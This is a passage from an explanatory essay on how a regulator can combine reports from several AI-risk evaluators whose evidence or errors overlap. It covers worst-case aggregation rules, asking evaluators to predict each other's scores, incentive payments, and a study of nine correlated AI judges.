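| either flags it | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| both flag it | 5 | 6.25 | 7.5 |

If the errors are unrelated, the regulator should block any model that either evaluator flags. But if the second evaluator's correct flags all repeat the first's and its false alarms are all new, that rule gives only 7.5. De Oliveira and colleagues proved that no rule guarantees more than 8.5. Any rule that uses the second evaluator guarantees less.

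One particular correlation shows why. Suppose the first evaluator flags every model that the second flags. Among 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 safe models, the results are then:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the model | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Only the first flags it | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Neither flags it | 100 | 500 | 17% |

With these payoffs, blocking is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 40%. The regulator should therefore block the first two groups and allow the third, as the first evaluator recommends. The second evaluator's report changes the estimated risk but never the decision. A regulator who knew this correlation could get at most 8.5, so one who does not know it cannot guarantee more.

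### Why one evaluator is enough

The general proof describes each rule by the share of dangerous models it blocks and the share of safe models it blocks. On a graph with these two shares as axes, the rules that use only the first evaluator fill a four-sided shape. Its corners are the rules that block nothing, block only the models the evaluator flags, block only the models it clears, and block everything. The rules that use only the second evaluator fill a similar shape.

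There is always a correlation under which a regulator who knows it can reach exactly the points in the smallest region that contains both shapes and has no dents. Under this correlation, the combined evidence is the weakest that still ranks above both evaluators in the Blackwell order. In the example, this is the correlation in the last table.

Each additional percentage point of dangerous models blocked adds a fixed amount to the payoff, and each point of safe models blocked subtracts a fixed amount, so the payoff is always highest at a corner of the region. Every corner of the combined region is also a corner of one of the original shapes, so the regulator can reach it with one evaluator alone. In the example, the corners that matter are worth 0 (block nothing), 6.5, 8.5 and 5 (block everything).

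The theorem covers any number of evaluators, each with any number of possible results, as long as there are only two states and two options. It also holds if the regulator knows the error rates only within a range. The best evaluator is then the one with the best worst case. For instance, if the first evaluator might flag anywhere from 75% to 95% of dangerous models, following it guarantees only 6.25, and the regulator should follow the second.

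### When one mistake is worse than the other

As with auditors A and C earlier, the best evaluator depends on the relative size of the two payoffs. Here, a correct block is worth 1.5 times what a wrong one costs. For other ratios, the rule with the highest guarantee is:

| Value of a correct block ÷ cost of a wrong one | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Block every model |
| 1 to 5 | Follow the first evaluator |
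| 0.2 to 1 | Follow the second evaluator |
| Below 0.2 | Allow every model |

A prior of 10% instead of 50% makes all the boundaries nine times as high. A regulator with a ratio of 1.5 should then allow every model, because neither evaluator's flag raises the risk above 40%.

The regulator's choice depends only on the ratio of the two payoffs, so if both were a thousand times larger, it would still follow the first evaluator and ignore the second. De Oliveira and colleagues contrast this with people who ignore information because it takes effort to use, and who would use more of it if the stakes rose.

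### Giving each choice to a specialist

A regulator with more options may need more than one evaluator. In the paper, the second choice is whether to give a treatment for flu. In the AI version, suppose the regulator decides both whether to bar a model from public release, with the payoffs above, and whether to lift an existing ban on its use in hospitals. Lifting the ban has a payoff of 30 if the model is safe and -20 if it is dangerous.

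| Decision | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Bar public release if the evaluator flags the model | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Lift the hospital ban if the evaluator clears it | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Both decisions | 15 | 15 |

Using either evaluator for both decisions guarantees 15. Using the first for public release and the second for hospitals guarantees 17. Each decision then depends on only one report, so the correlation between the reports cannot affect the total. No rule guarantees more, because the correlation is least favourable for both decisions when the first evaluator flags everything the second flags.

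Under this rule, if the second evaluator flags a model that the first clears, the regulator leaves both restrictions unchanged and gets zero, although changing both would give 10 whether the model is dangerous or safe. Leaving them unchanged doesn't lower the guarantee, because this combination of results never occurs under the least favourable correlation. The regulator can therefore change both restrictions in these cases and still guarantee 17.

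The same method works for a single scale of options. Suppose the regulator can allow a model, restrict it or ban it. Restricting is worth 30 if the model is dangerous and costs 20 if it is safe, and a ban is worth 50 or costs 50. The choice then has two steps:

| Step | Added value if dangerous | Added cost if safe | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From allowing to restricting | 30 | 20 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
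| From restricting to banning | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first evaluator should decide the first step and the second evaluator the second, which guarantees 12, compared with 10 for either evaluator alone. The regulator then bans a model that both evaluators flag, restricts a model that only one of them flags, and allows the rest.

De Oliveira and colleagues showed that when there are two states, any choice between two or more options can be split into steps like this, so the number of evaluators needed is at most one less than the number of options. A regulator who can allow, restrict or ban needs at most two evaluators, even if thirty are available.

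An extra evaluator raises the guarantee only if it is better than all the others for at least one decision. Suppose a third evaluator flags 72% of dangerous models and 28% of safe ones. It is worth 8 for the decision about public release and 8 for the decision about hospitals, and this total of 16 makes it the best choice for a regulator who can hire only one evaluator. But a regulator who has the other two can ignore it, because for each decision, one of those two is better. This is a reason to hire specialists instead of several good generalists.

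### Unanimous evaluators

When there are two states, one of the rules with the highest guarantee always stays within the range of the evaluators' recommendations, so it follows them when they all recommend the same option.

Following a unanimous recommendation can lead to the wrong decision when the regulator knows that the evidence is conditionally independent. In the first section's example, two scores of 30% with a prior of 10% combined to 62%. If the regulator blocks models above 50%, each evaluator on its own recommends allowing the model, but together their evidence justifies blocking it. A regulator who always follows unanimous recommendations can't detect danger this way, which may be a serious loss if several evaluators have each found real signs of danger that are insufficient on their own.

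### When the regulator sees only scores

So far the regulator has known each evaluator's result and how often that result occurs for dangerous and safe models. The guarantee is no lower if the regulator sees only a score instead of the result. A score contains everything that one evaluator's evidence reveals about the danger on its own. It omits only information that would become useful in combination with other evidence, and under the least favourable correlation that information adds nothing. The guarantee therefore never includes any benefit from combinations like the two attacks in the first section.

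Even bare recommendations to block or allow are enough when there are two states, but they may not be when there are three or more. De Oliveira and colleagues give an abstract example that can be recast with 300 models, of which 100 are dangerous only in biology, 100 are dangerous only in cybersecurity, and 100 are harmless. Blocking a dangerous model is worth 1, and blocking a harmless one is worth −0.9. One evaluator can tell whether a model is dangerous in biology, and the other can tell whether it is dangerous in cybersecurity.

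When the biology evaluator finds nothing, the model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous in cybersecurity, so the evaluator still recommends blocking it. The cybersecurity evaluator reasons the same way, so both recommend blocking all 300 models, for a total payoff of 110. A regulator who saw their findings would block only the 200 dangerous models and get a payoff of 200. This also shows that a single yes-or-no decision may require two evaluators when there are more than two states.

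### Following one evaluator at random

*A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) considers a panel of evaluators with identical error rates. Since no evaluator is better than the others, the regulator can pick one at random and follow its recommendation. If 60 of 100 evaluators flag a model, the regulator has a 60% chance of blocking it. A regulator who finds a lottery hard to defend could name one evaluator in advance and be right just as often.

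A randomly chosen evaluator is right equally often under every correlation. If the evaluators always agree with one another, no rule can do better, so no rule has a higher guarantee. Majority voting can do much worse. Suppose there are 101 evaluators, and each is right about 70% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones:

| Rule | Unrelated errors | All evaluators agree | Least favourable correlation |
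|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | almost 100% right | 70% right | 41% right |
| Follow one at random | 70% right | 70% right | 70% right |

In the worst case for majority voting, all 101 evaluators are right about 41% of the models. For each of the other models, 50 evaluators are right and 51 are wrong. Every evaluator is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is wrong about 59% of the models.

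The random rule also has the lowest regret if the panel is large enough. Regret is how far the regulator's share of correct decisions falls short of that of someone who sees the same recommendations and knows the correlation. The panel must have at least 1/m members, where m is the smaller of the share of dangerous models that an evaluator misses and the share of safe models that it flags. Four evaluators are enough if each is right about 70% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones, and ten are enough if both figures are 90%. In panels of this size, someone who knows the correlation can use the exact number of flags to tell whether a model is dangerous, but the regulator cannot interpret that number without knowing the correlation.

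For smaller panels, the random rule can be a poor choice. Suppose two evaluators each flag 40% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 50%. A flag is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Under the formula that Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues derived, when the two evaluators disagree, the regulator blocks the model with probability 90% instead of the random rule's 50%, which reduces the regret from 0.25 to 0.09.

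### Limiting the possible correlation

Levy and Razin (2020), in *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures*, allow only limited correlation. Their decision maker already has the scores, so their approach suits a single case. De Oliveira and colleagues' regulator chooses a rule before seeing any scores, which suits a published guideline.

Their limit is a number a, which is at least 1. For every combination of results and truth, the actual probability must be at most a times, and at least 1/a times, what it would be if the errors were unrelated. The combined odds then lie within a factor of a² of the odds for conditionally independent evidence:

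Independent odds ÷ a² ≤ combined odds ≤ independent odds × a²

For two scores of 30% and a prior of 10%, the range is:

| Limit a | Possible combined scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 1.2 | 53% to 70% |
| 1.5 | 42% to 79% |
| 2 | 29% to 87% |

The range is narrower if the regulator also knows the evaluators' error rates. If both scores come from tests like those in the first section, which flag 90% of dangerous models and 23% of safe ones, the range for a limit of 1.5 shrinks to between 52% and 71%.

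Levy and Razin assume that a cautious decision maker judges each option by the least favourable score in the range. A regulator's decision can then depend on how it describes the payoffs. Suppose a is 2, a correct block is again worth 30 and a wrong one loses 20. Blocking could lose about 5 on average and allowing gives zero, so the regulator allows the model. If the regulator instead counts a missed danger as a loss of 30 and a correct block as zero, allowing could lose about 26 on average and blocking about 14, so it blocks the model. The decision changes even though the difference in payoff between blocking and allowing is the same in each state. De Oliveira and colleagues' method avoids this because the prior is fixed when the regulator chooses the rule, so the new description lowers every rule's payoff by the same amount.

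A fixed limit also works less well as the number of evaluators grows. With ten scores of 30% and a limit of 2, every possible combined score is above 99.99%. If all ten had read the same test result, the correct combined score would be 30%. Any finite limit excludes this case because it requires every combination of results to have some chance of occurring, including those in which evaluators disagree.

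Levy and Razin show the same effect in securities built from many loans. Suppose such a security fails only if the share of its loans that default exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is above the average default rate. With enough loans, the security gets the top rating under any fixed limit, even though it is as risky as a single loan if the loans in fact all default together. A regulator would therefore have to raise the limit as its panel grows, and would need some evidence of how fast to raise it.

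### What partial knowledge of the overlap recovers

The main objection to guarding against every correlation is that it can discard much useful evidence. If 101 evaluators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is almost always right, while following one evaluator at random is right only 70% of the time. Real evaluators are also unlikely to produce a wrong majority of 51 to 50 on most models. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose looking for mild restrictions on the correlation under which majority rules do better.

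De Oliveira and colleagues reply that their method is for settings where correlations are hard to establish and the worst case is the primary concern, such as public guidelines and the design of AI systems. They add that a small change in the correlation changes a rule's payoff only slightly, so the guarantee still roughly holds if the regulator's assumptions are slightly wrong. The regret result adds some support, because the random rule still performs best for large panels even though regret penalises wasted evidence.

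How much the regulator gives up varies widely. In the example with two evaluators, the second would add only 0.25 to the payoff of 8.5 if the errors were unrelated. Under Levy and Razin's limit, blocking every model that either evaluator flags guarantees 7.5 + 1.25/a, which is more than 8.5 only if a is below 1.25. To be sure of gaining any of the 0.25, the regulator would therefore have to know the probability of each combination of results to within 25%.

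An assurance that two evaluators' results are related only because they used a common dataset doesn't help the regulator. De Oliveira and colleagues observe that any correlation would still be possible, since the dataset could contain both evaluators' complete results. Knowing exactly how the two evaluators' results relate is more useful, because the regulator can then treat the pair as one evaluator. For example, two evaluators with errors known to be unrelated would count as one worth 8.75, which the regulator could compare with a third whose overlap with them is unknown. This doesn't work if the pairs whose relationship is known share an evaluator, and de Oliveira and colleagues leave that case open.

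The previous section's assumption of diminishing returns also recovers little of the improvement that all the evaluators' evidence could bring. Under the weaker form of the assumption, following one of k evaluators at random secures 1/k of that improvement, and Neyman and Roughgarden showed that no rule can guarantee a larger share. Averaging does better under their stronger form, but *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) notes that the guaranteed share still falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of evaluators.

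Guo, Li and Mu object that the best single evaluator is too low a standard for a regulator who has a record of which scores occurred together. The regulator can learn a great deal from such a record, as in their example of 300 models in the previous section, but not always. In another of their examples, the regulator can use the record to guarantee a payoff of 1.64, the same as from the better evaluator alone, while knowing that the errors are unrelated would give 1.67.

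For the two evaluators worth 8.5 and 6.5, a record of how often both flag the same model is sometimes enough to determine the value of combining them. If both flag the same model 20% of the time, only one correlation fits their error rates, and blocking every model that either flags is worth 9. If both flag the same model 25% of the time, as they would if their errors were unrelated, that rule could be worth anything from 7.5 to 10. To find the value, the regulator would also need to know how many of the models flagged by both were dangerous.

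## Evaluators who share evidence: asking each to predict another's score

So far the regulator has had to guess how much the evaluators' evidence overlaps or guard against the worst case. It can also learn about the overlap indirectly by asking each evaluator what score it expects another to report. Suppose a developer gives three evaluators the same file of internal results, and each evaluator also runs a private test. All three scores reflect the file, but the regulator cannot see how much of each score comes from it. METR's growing reliance on Anthropic's data suggests that such panels may become common.

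### A total made of separate pieces

In the partial information model, which Satopää and colleagues proposed for probability forecasts, evaluators differ only because they have used different parts of the available evidence. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, by Frongillo, Monroe, Neyman and Waggoner, uses an additive version. The quantity of interest is a sum of independent pieces, and some subset of the evaluators sees each piece. Each piece is zero on average, so an evaluator's best estimate of the total is the sum of the pieces it has seen.

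The scores here are points of risk above or below the normal level for such a model, not probabilities, and points from separate hazards add up. Suppose the developer's file reveals 2 points, and the evaluators' private tests reveal 1, 1 and 0. The evaluators report 3, 3 and 2, and the correct total is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4.

| Rule | Weight on the file | Weight on each private test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
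| Average of the scores | 1 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| Half the sum | 1.5 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Sum of the scores | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| All the evidence | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The average gives too little weight to the private findings, and the sum counts the file three times. Half the sum is correct here only by coincidence, because it overstates the file by one point and understates the private findings by the same amount. If the file had contributed 1 point and the private tests 2, 2 and 1, the scores would again be 3, 3 and 2, but the correct total would be 6. In general, if the file contributes s points, the total is 8 − 2s, so the three scores are compatible with any total.

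Now the regulator asks the first evaluator to predict the second's score. The first evaluator knows that the second has read the file, which is worth 2 points. It knows nothing about the second's private test, which is zero on average, so it predicts 2. The regulator subtracts this from each score, recovers the private findings of 1, 1 and 0, and gets the correct total of 4. For n evaluators who share one file, the formula is:

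Total = sum of the scores − (n − 1) × prediction

The second evaluator reports 3, so the prediction is wrong. The error does not matter, because the regulator wants to know only what the two evaluators have in common.

The question can also help the regulator combine probabilities. In the first section's example, two evaluators each report a score of 30%. If the scores rest on the same test result, each evaluator expects the other to report 30%. If they rest on separate tests, an evaluator whose test flagged the model thinks the other test has a 43% chance of flagging it too, so it expects a score of about 14% on average. The regulator would be able to tell from the predictions whether the combined score should be 30% or 62%.

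Asking the evaluators to predict each other's scores would not help in the example with the two attacks. Each evaluator knows that the other always reports 50%, so both predict 50%, just as they would if they had shared all their evidence.

### What the scores alone can guarantee

Without predictions, a regulator has to compromise. Neyman and Roughgarden measure a rule by the share it achieves of the improvement over the prior that seeing all the evidence would bring. If diminishing returns is the only assumption, no rule can guarantee a share above 1/k, which the regulator can get by following one of k evaluators at random.

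To see why, suppose a coin toss decides between two situations. In one, two evaluators both know the truth. In the other, each holds half of a puzzle like the one with the two attacks, so both report the prior. Averaged over the two situations, the second evaluator's evidence adds exactly as much as the first's, so the assumption holds. But the regulator can learn the truth from the scores only half the time.

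Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stronger assumption, which they call projective substitutes. When any one evaluator reveals its evidence, every group of evaluators must become at least as good at predicting what any other group believes. The partial information model satisfies this, because each revealed piece leaves one fewer to guess. The guarantees are then:

| Evaluators | One at random | Average | Upper limit for any rule without the prior | Average, moved away from the prior |
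|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

Averaging secures almost twice as much as a random evaluator, and no rule without the prior can do better than twice as much. Neyman and Roughgarden explain the limit with evaluators who each measure a different component of the total. Suppose there are three components with a typical size of 5, which the evaluators know and the regulator does not. The evaluators measure 6, 6 and 5, so the total is 17. Each adds the typical size of the two components it has not seen, so the reports are 16, 16 and 15. A regulator who knew the prior expectation of 15 could triple the average's distance from it and get 17. Without the prior, the regulator cannot tell a high typical size from unusually high measurements, so the best it can do is average the reports, which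 gives 15.67.

Moving the average away from the prior helps when the evaluators have private evidence, but how far to move it depends on how much evidence they share. For the panel with the file, the prior expectation is zero, so moving the average away from it means multiplying by a factor. The table shows the best factor, which depends on how much the file's contribution usually varies from model to model compared with each private test's contribution.

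| Variance of the file's contribution : variance of each private test's | Best factor | Combined score for 3, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 1.15 | 3.1 |
| 1 : 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1 : 4 | 2.14 | 5.7 |

For a panel of k evaluators, the best factor is 1 if they have no private evidence and k if they have no shared evidence, so for three evaluators it ranges from 1 to 3. A regulator who does not know the overlap needs one factor for all these cases. Neyman and Roughgarden recommend 1.29 for two evaluators and 1.42 for three, rising towards 1.73 for large panels. For the scores of 3, 3 and 2, the factor of 1.42 gives 3.8. In a large panel with entirely separate evidence, a factor of 1.73 is far too small, so even a regulator who knows the prior secures only about 2.6/k.

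Neyman found the best rule for a panel of n evaluators who share exactly one piece of evidence, which multiplies the sum of their scores by 2/(n + 1). With three evaluators, the rule gives half the sum and guarantees at least 75% of the possible improvement. With ten, it guarantees only 33%.

A regulator can estimate how much evidence two evaluators usually share from their past scores, even if the outcomes were never known. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the variance of a calibrated evaluator's scores measures how much evidence it uses, and the covariance of two evaluators' scores measures how much of it they share. The researchers fitted such a model to forecasts of political events and to 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. In both cases it was more accurate than the usual averages. The students had all seen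 the same photographs, but the model treats them as having different information because they may have noticed different things. Similarly, two evaluators who read the same file may share only the evidence they both noticed in it.

Such a record shows the typical overlap for a panel, whereas a prediction shows how much the shared evidence contributed to the scores for one model. A regulator who knew only that the file and the private tests usually vary equally would combine scores of 3, 3 and 2 into a 4 every time, although the right answer might be 2 or 6.

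### One question for each evaluator

One prediction is enough only if the evaluators' evidence overlaps in a single piece that all of them have seen. Suppose the second and third evaluators also ran the same public benchmark, which added one point to each of their scores. The scores are now 3, 4 and 3, and the correct total is 5. The first evaluator still predicts 2 for the second, so the formula gives 10 − 4 = 6 and counts the benchmark twice.

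Frongillo and colleagues proved that, in the partial information model, the regulator can always get the exact total by asking each evaluator one well-chosen question. The regulator puts the evaluators in some order, asks the first to estimate the total, and asks each of the others how much of the total it expects the earlier answers to leave out. The evaluators do not see the earlier answers, so they have to reason about what those answers probably contain.

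| Evaluator | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | File (2), private test (1) | 3 |
| Second | File (2), private test (1), benchmark (1) | 2 |
| Third | File (2), private test (0), benchmark (1) | 0 |

The answers add up to 5. Each piece of evidence is counted once, in the answer of the first evaluator in the order who has it. Without the benchmark, the answers would be 3, 1 and 0, which again add up to the correct total of 4.

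If the regulator can ask only d questions of a panel of n evaluators, the lowest worst-case error it can achieve is 1 − d/n, where error is the share of the possible improvement that the rule misses. With four questions and ten evaluators, the error is 60%, and each further question reduces it by ten percentage points. The regulator achieves this by picking d evaluators at random and asking them the same kind of questions. The worst case is a panel whose evidence is all private, because the answers then give no information about what the unasked evaluators know.

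The last evaluator in a long order has a hard task, since it must reason about answers that themselves depend on guesses about earlier answers. The regulator can limit the depth of this reasoning and ask more questions instead. For nine evaluators, the smallest worst-case errors for rules that take weighted sums of the answers are:

| What the regulator asks for | Answers needed | Error |
|---|---|---|
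| Each evaluator's own score | 9 | 64% |
| Also, for each pair, one member's prediction of the other's score | 45 | 22% |
| Also, for each group of three, a prediction of such a prediction | 129 | 6% |

In this model, one evaluator's prediction of another's score is the sum of the pieces of evidence both have, and a third evaluator's prediction of that prediction is the sum of the pieces all three have. The number of evaluators these chains of predictions need to include grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the panel's size. With 100 evaluators, chains of up to ten are enough to bring the error below 7%.

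The model also provides a check on the answers, because it implies that the two evaluators in a pair should predict the same number for each other. If the first predicts 2 for the second and the second predicts 3 for the first, at least one of them has misjudged what the other knows.

### Paying for honest answers

An evaluator who wants a particular decision could misstate its prediction. If the first evaluator predicts 3 instead of 2, the regulator's total falls from 4 to 2. Frongillo and colleagues discourage this with payments based on squared loss:

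Payment for a score = 1 − (score − outcome)²

Payment for a prediction = 1 − (prediction − other evaluator's score)²

An evaluator earns the most on average by reporting what it expects. The second evaluator's pay depends on the outcome, so it reports its score honestly. The first evaluator's pay for its prediction depends on that score, so it predicts honestly too. Longer chains work the same way if the last evaluator's pay in each chain depends on the outcome. If evaluators were paid only for matching one another, they could all report zero and collect the full payment.

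*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) suggests paying every evaluator for the accuracy of the panel's average, without asking extra questions. An evaluator then has a reason to exaggerate its private finding, because averaging will dilute it. In the example with the file, the evaluators could triple their private findings and report 5, 5 and 2, which average to 4. Peker tested the idea with people who estimated how often a biased coin would land heads, some of whom had seen extra flips. On average, they gave their private evidence more weight. However, the regulator can then no longer read any single score as an evaluator's honest opinion, and these payments also depend on the outcome.

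### When the majority is wrong

Earlier work on such questions dealt mainly with large crowds. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to vote on a question and to predict how others would vote. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many people to choose Philadelphia. Philadelphia therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and the rule picks Harrisburg.

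Prelec and colleagues used a simplified model of this question, and of a similar one about Columbia, South Carolina, to show that votes and confidence are not enough:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "yes" | 67%, each 67% sure | 67%, each 67% sure |
| Votes for "no" | 33%, each 83% sure | 33%, each 83% sure |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
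| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only the first two rows gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted that the vote would be nearly even and the rule seldom overturned the majority.

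The test on art prices is probably the closest parallel to AI evaluation. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so each leans towards a low price when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The majority vote in effect counted the same base rate once for each voter. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a high price needed only about 25% of the votes instead of 50%. If AI evaluators all know that few models are dangerous, a majority vote could miss dangerous models in the same way.

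### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019) apply the idea to numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. Suppose evaluators want to know what share of attacks on a model succeed. The true figure is 60%, but the developer's file suggests 40%. Each evaluator also tries its own sample of attacks and gives the file and the sample equal weight. The average estimate in a large panel is 50%, and adding evaluators does not improve it because they have all read the same file.

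The evaluators' predictions reveal the bias. An evaluator who believes the figure is 50% expects the others' samples to show about 50%, and expects the others to move halfway from there to the file's 40%. The average prediction is therefore 45%. Palley and Soll's simplest method, the minimal pivot, moves the average away from the prediction by the difference between them:

Minimal pivot = 50% + (50% − 45%) = 55%

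*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the correction, which here gives exactly 60%. If the evaluators had given their own samples only a quarter of the weight, the doubled correction would give 52.5%. Rilling proved that, in large panels of this kind, doubling is the strongest fixed correction that never has a larger expected squared error than the plain average.

He compared the methods on twelve datasets, with panels of 46 to 165 people. The minimal pivot had a smaller error than the average on all twelve, and the doubled version had the smallest error of any method on eight. The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% in an experiment with coins where everyone had private evidence, but by less than 2% for basketball results. Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped most with nearly fair coins and least with strongly biased ones, because people pulled their estimates towards 50%.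 This is a drawback for AI evaluation, where many dangers have probabilities near zero.

A regulator also has to know whether private tests measure the same thing. In the attack example, every sample is a noisy measurement of the same figure, so the regulator should average the samples. In the risk-points example, the tests find different hazards, so the regulator should add the findings. For the scores of 3, 3 and 2, Rilling's formula happens to give the correct total of 4. With ten evaluators and separate hazards, the correction would have to be nine times the difference instead of twice.

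### Two evaluators who only recommend

Two evaluators may give the regulator only recommendations to block or allow. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, studied whether predictions help in that case. They again measured regret in correct decisions, but relative to someone who also sees both evaluators' evidence.

| What the regulator assumes | Kind of rule | Regret without predictions | Regret with predictions |
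|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditionally independent evidence | No randomness | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Conditionally independent evidence | Randomness allowed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, with equally good evaluators whose findings always determine their recommendations | Randomness allowed | 0.172 | 0.167 |

The largest improvement comes from following whichever evaluator better predicted the other's recommendation. Suppose the first evaluator recommends blocking the model and gives a 40% chance that the second will too. The second recommends allowing it and gives a 20% chance that the first will recommend blocking. The first's prediction was off by 40 points and the second's by 80, so the regulator blocks the model. But a regulator who tosses a coin whenever the two disagree has lower regret without asking for any predictions.

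Predictions of another evaluator's report seem more useful when the reports are scores. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) found that such predictions significantly improve accuracy for two forecasters if one has all the other's evidence, or if both have conditionally independent evidence of the same kind. Accuracy improves further if the forecasters also predict each other's predictions.

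### Whether AI evaluators could answer

An evaluator can predict another's score only if it knows what kind of evidence the other has. Suppose that, in the example with the file, the first evaluator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the second has read it. It then predicts 1 instead of 2, and the regulator's total is 6 instead of 4. The formula multiplies an error in the prediction by n − 1, so in a panel of ten an error of half a point would shift the total by 4.5 points. Averaging several evaluators' predictions would reduce random errors, but not errors caused by a false belief they all share.

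Confidentiality agreements may prevent evaluators from learning even this much. A developer might forbid them to say whether they received a file, or which of its systems they tested. If the agreements allow it, the regulator could circulate the lists suggested earlier, which name the evidence but omit its contents. A prediction also reveals information. In the example, the 2 is exactly what the developer's file implies about the risk. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence, and it's unclear whether a prediction would count as a conclusion or as evidence.

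The pieces of evidence must also be independent, which rules out private tests that share a blind spot. If the evaluators do not realise they share one, their predictions will not reveal it. Frongillo and colleagues leave related evidence as an open problem, and point out that the general impossibility results apply again if the pieces can be related in any way at all.

The payments also depend on outcomes that the regulator may never observe. If it blocks a model, nobody learns whether the model would have caused harm, and if it allows the model, a rare disaster may not occur for years or at all. For such cases, Neyman and Roughgarden mention scoring people on how well they predict the organiser's final estimate. But if the developer's file is misleading, evaluators would earn more by repeating its error. Prelec and colleagues point to the Bayesian truth serum, which needs no outcome because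 it rewards accurate predictions of the vote and answers that turn out more popular than predicted. With only three evaluators, however, each answer is a third of the vote, so one careless answer could decide who gets paid.

When the evaluators are AI systems, the regulator may not need to ask them to predict each other's scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates how language models' answers are related from many earlier questions, without knowing the correct answers, and uses the estimate to combine their answers to new questions. Human organisations rarely assess enough AI models to make such an estimate possible.

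In the simplest case, where every evaluator receives the same file, the regulator could avoid using predictions. It could ask each evaluator to record one score after reading the file and another after running its own test. In the example, all three would first record 2, then 3, 3 and 2. The first scores would show the regulator the effect of the shared file. The evaluators would not need to know anything about one another, but this method would not reveal overlap that the regulator doesn't already know about, such as a public benchmark that two of them used.

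## Nine AI judges that count as two: measuring how far evaluators err together

Researchers can give several AI evaluators thousands of questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. Most of this work concerns AI judges, which are language models that grade text or other models' answers.

### The nine-judge study

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine judges 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judge decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

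| Developer | Judges | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 35%, 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | 30%, 33% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B | 28% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 34% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 32% |

Each judge had a list of 1,000 ones and zeros, with a one for every error. Kohli calculated the correlation between the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors do not help predict the other's, and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391, and pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

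All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, hardly more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently, and its majority vote was right on 94%. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, with difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. On three other sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best judge by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a regulator would have to know the answers to identify the best judge.

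Using judges from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When the judges had to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

### The effective number of evaluators

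Kohli's "two" is the effective number of evaluators, which is how many independent evaluators would give an average as reliable as the panel's. Suppose each of n evaluators has errors with variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nv + n(n − 1)ρv] ÷ n² = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

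The average of m independent evaluators has variance v/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18. Kohli's 95% interval runs from 2.07 to 2.31. As the number of judges n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2n/(n + 1), so a panel of any size is worth less than two independent evaluators.

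| Evaluators | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.5 |
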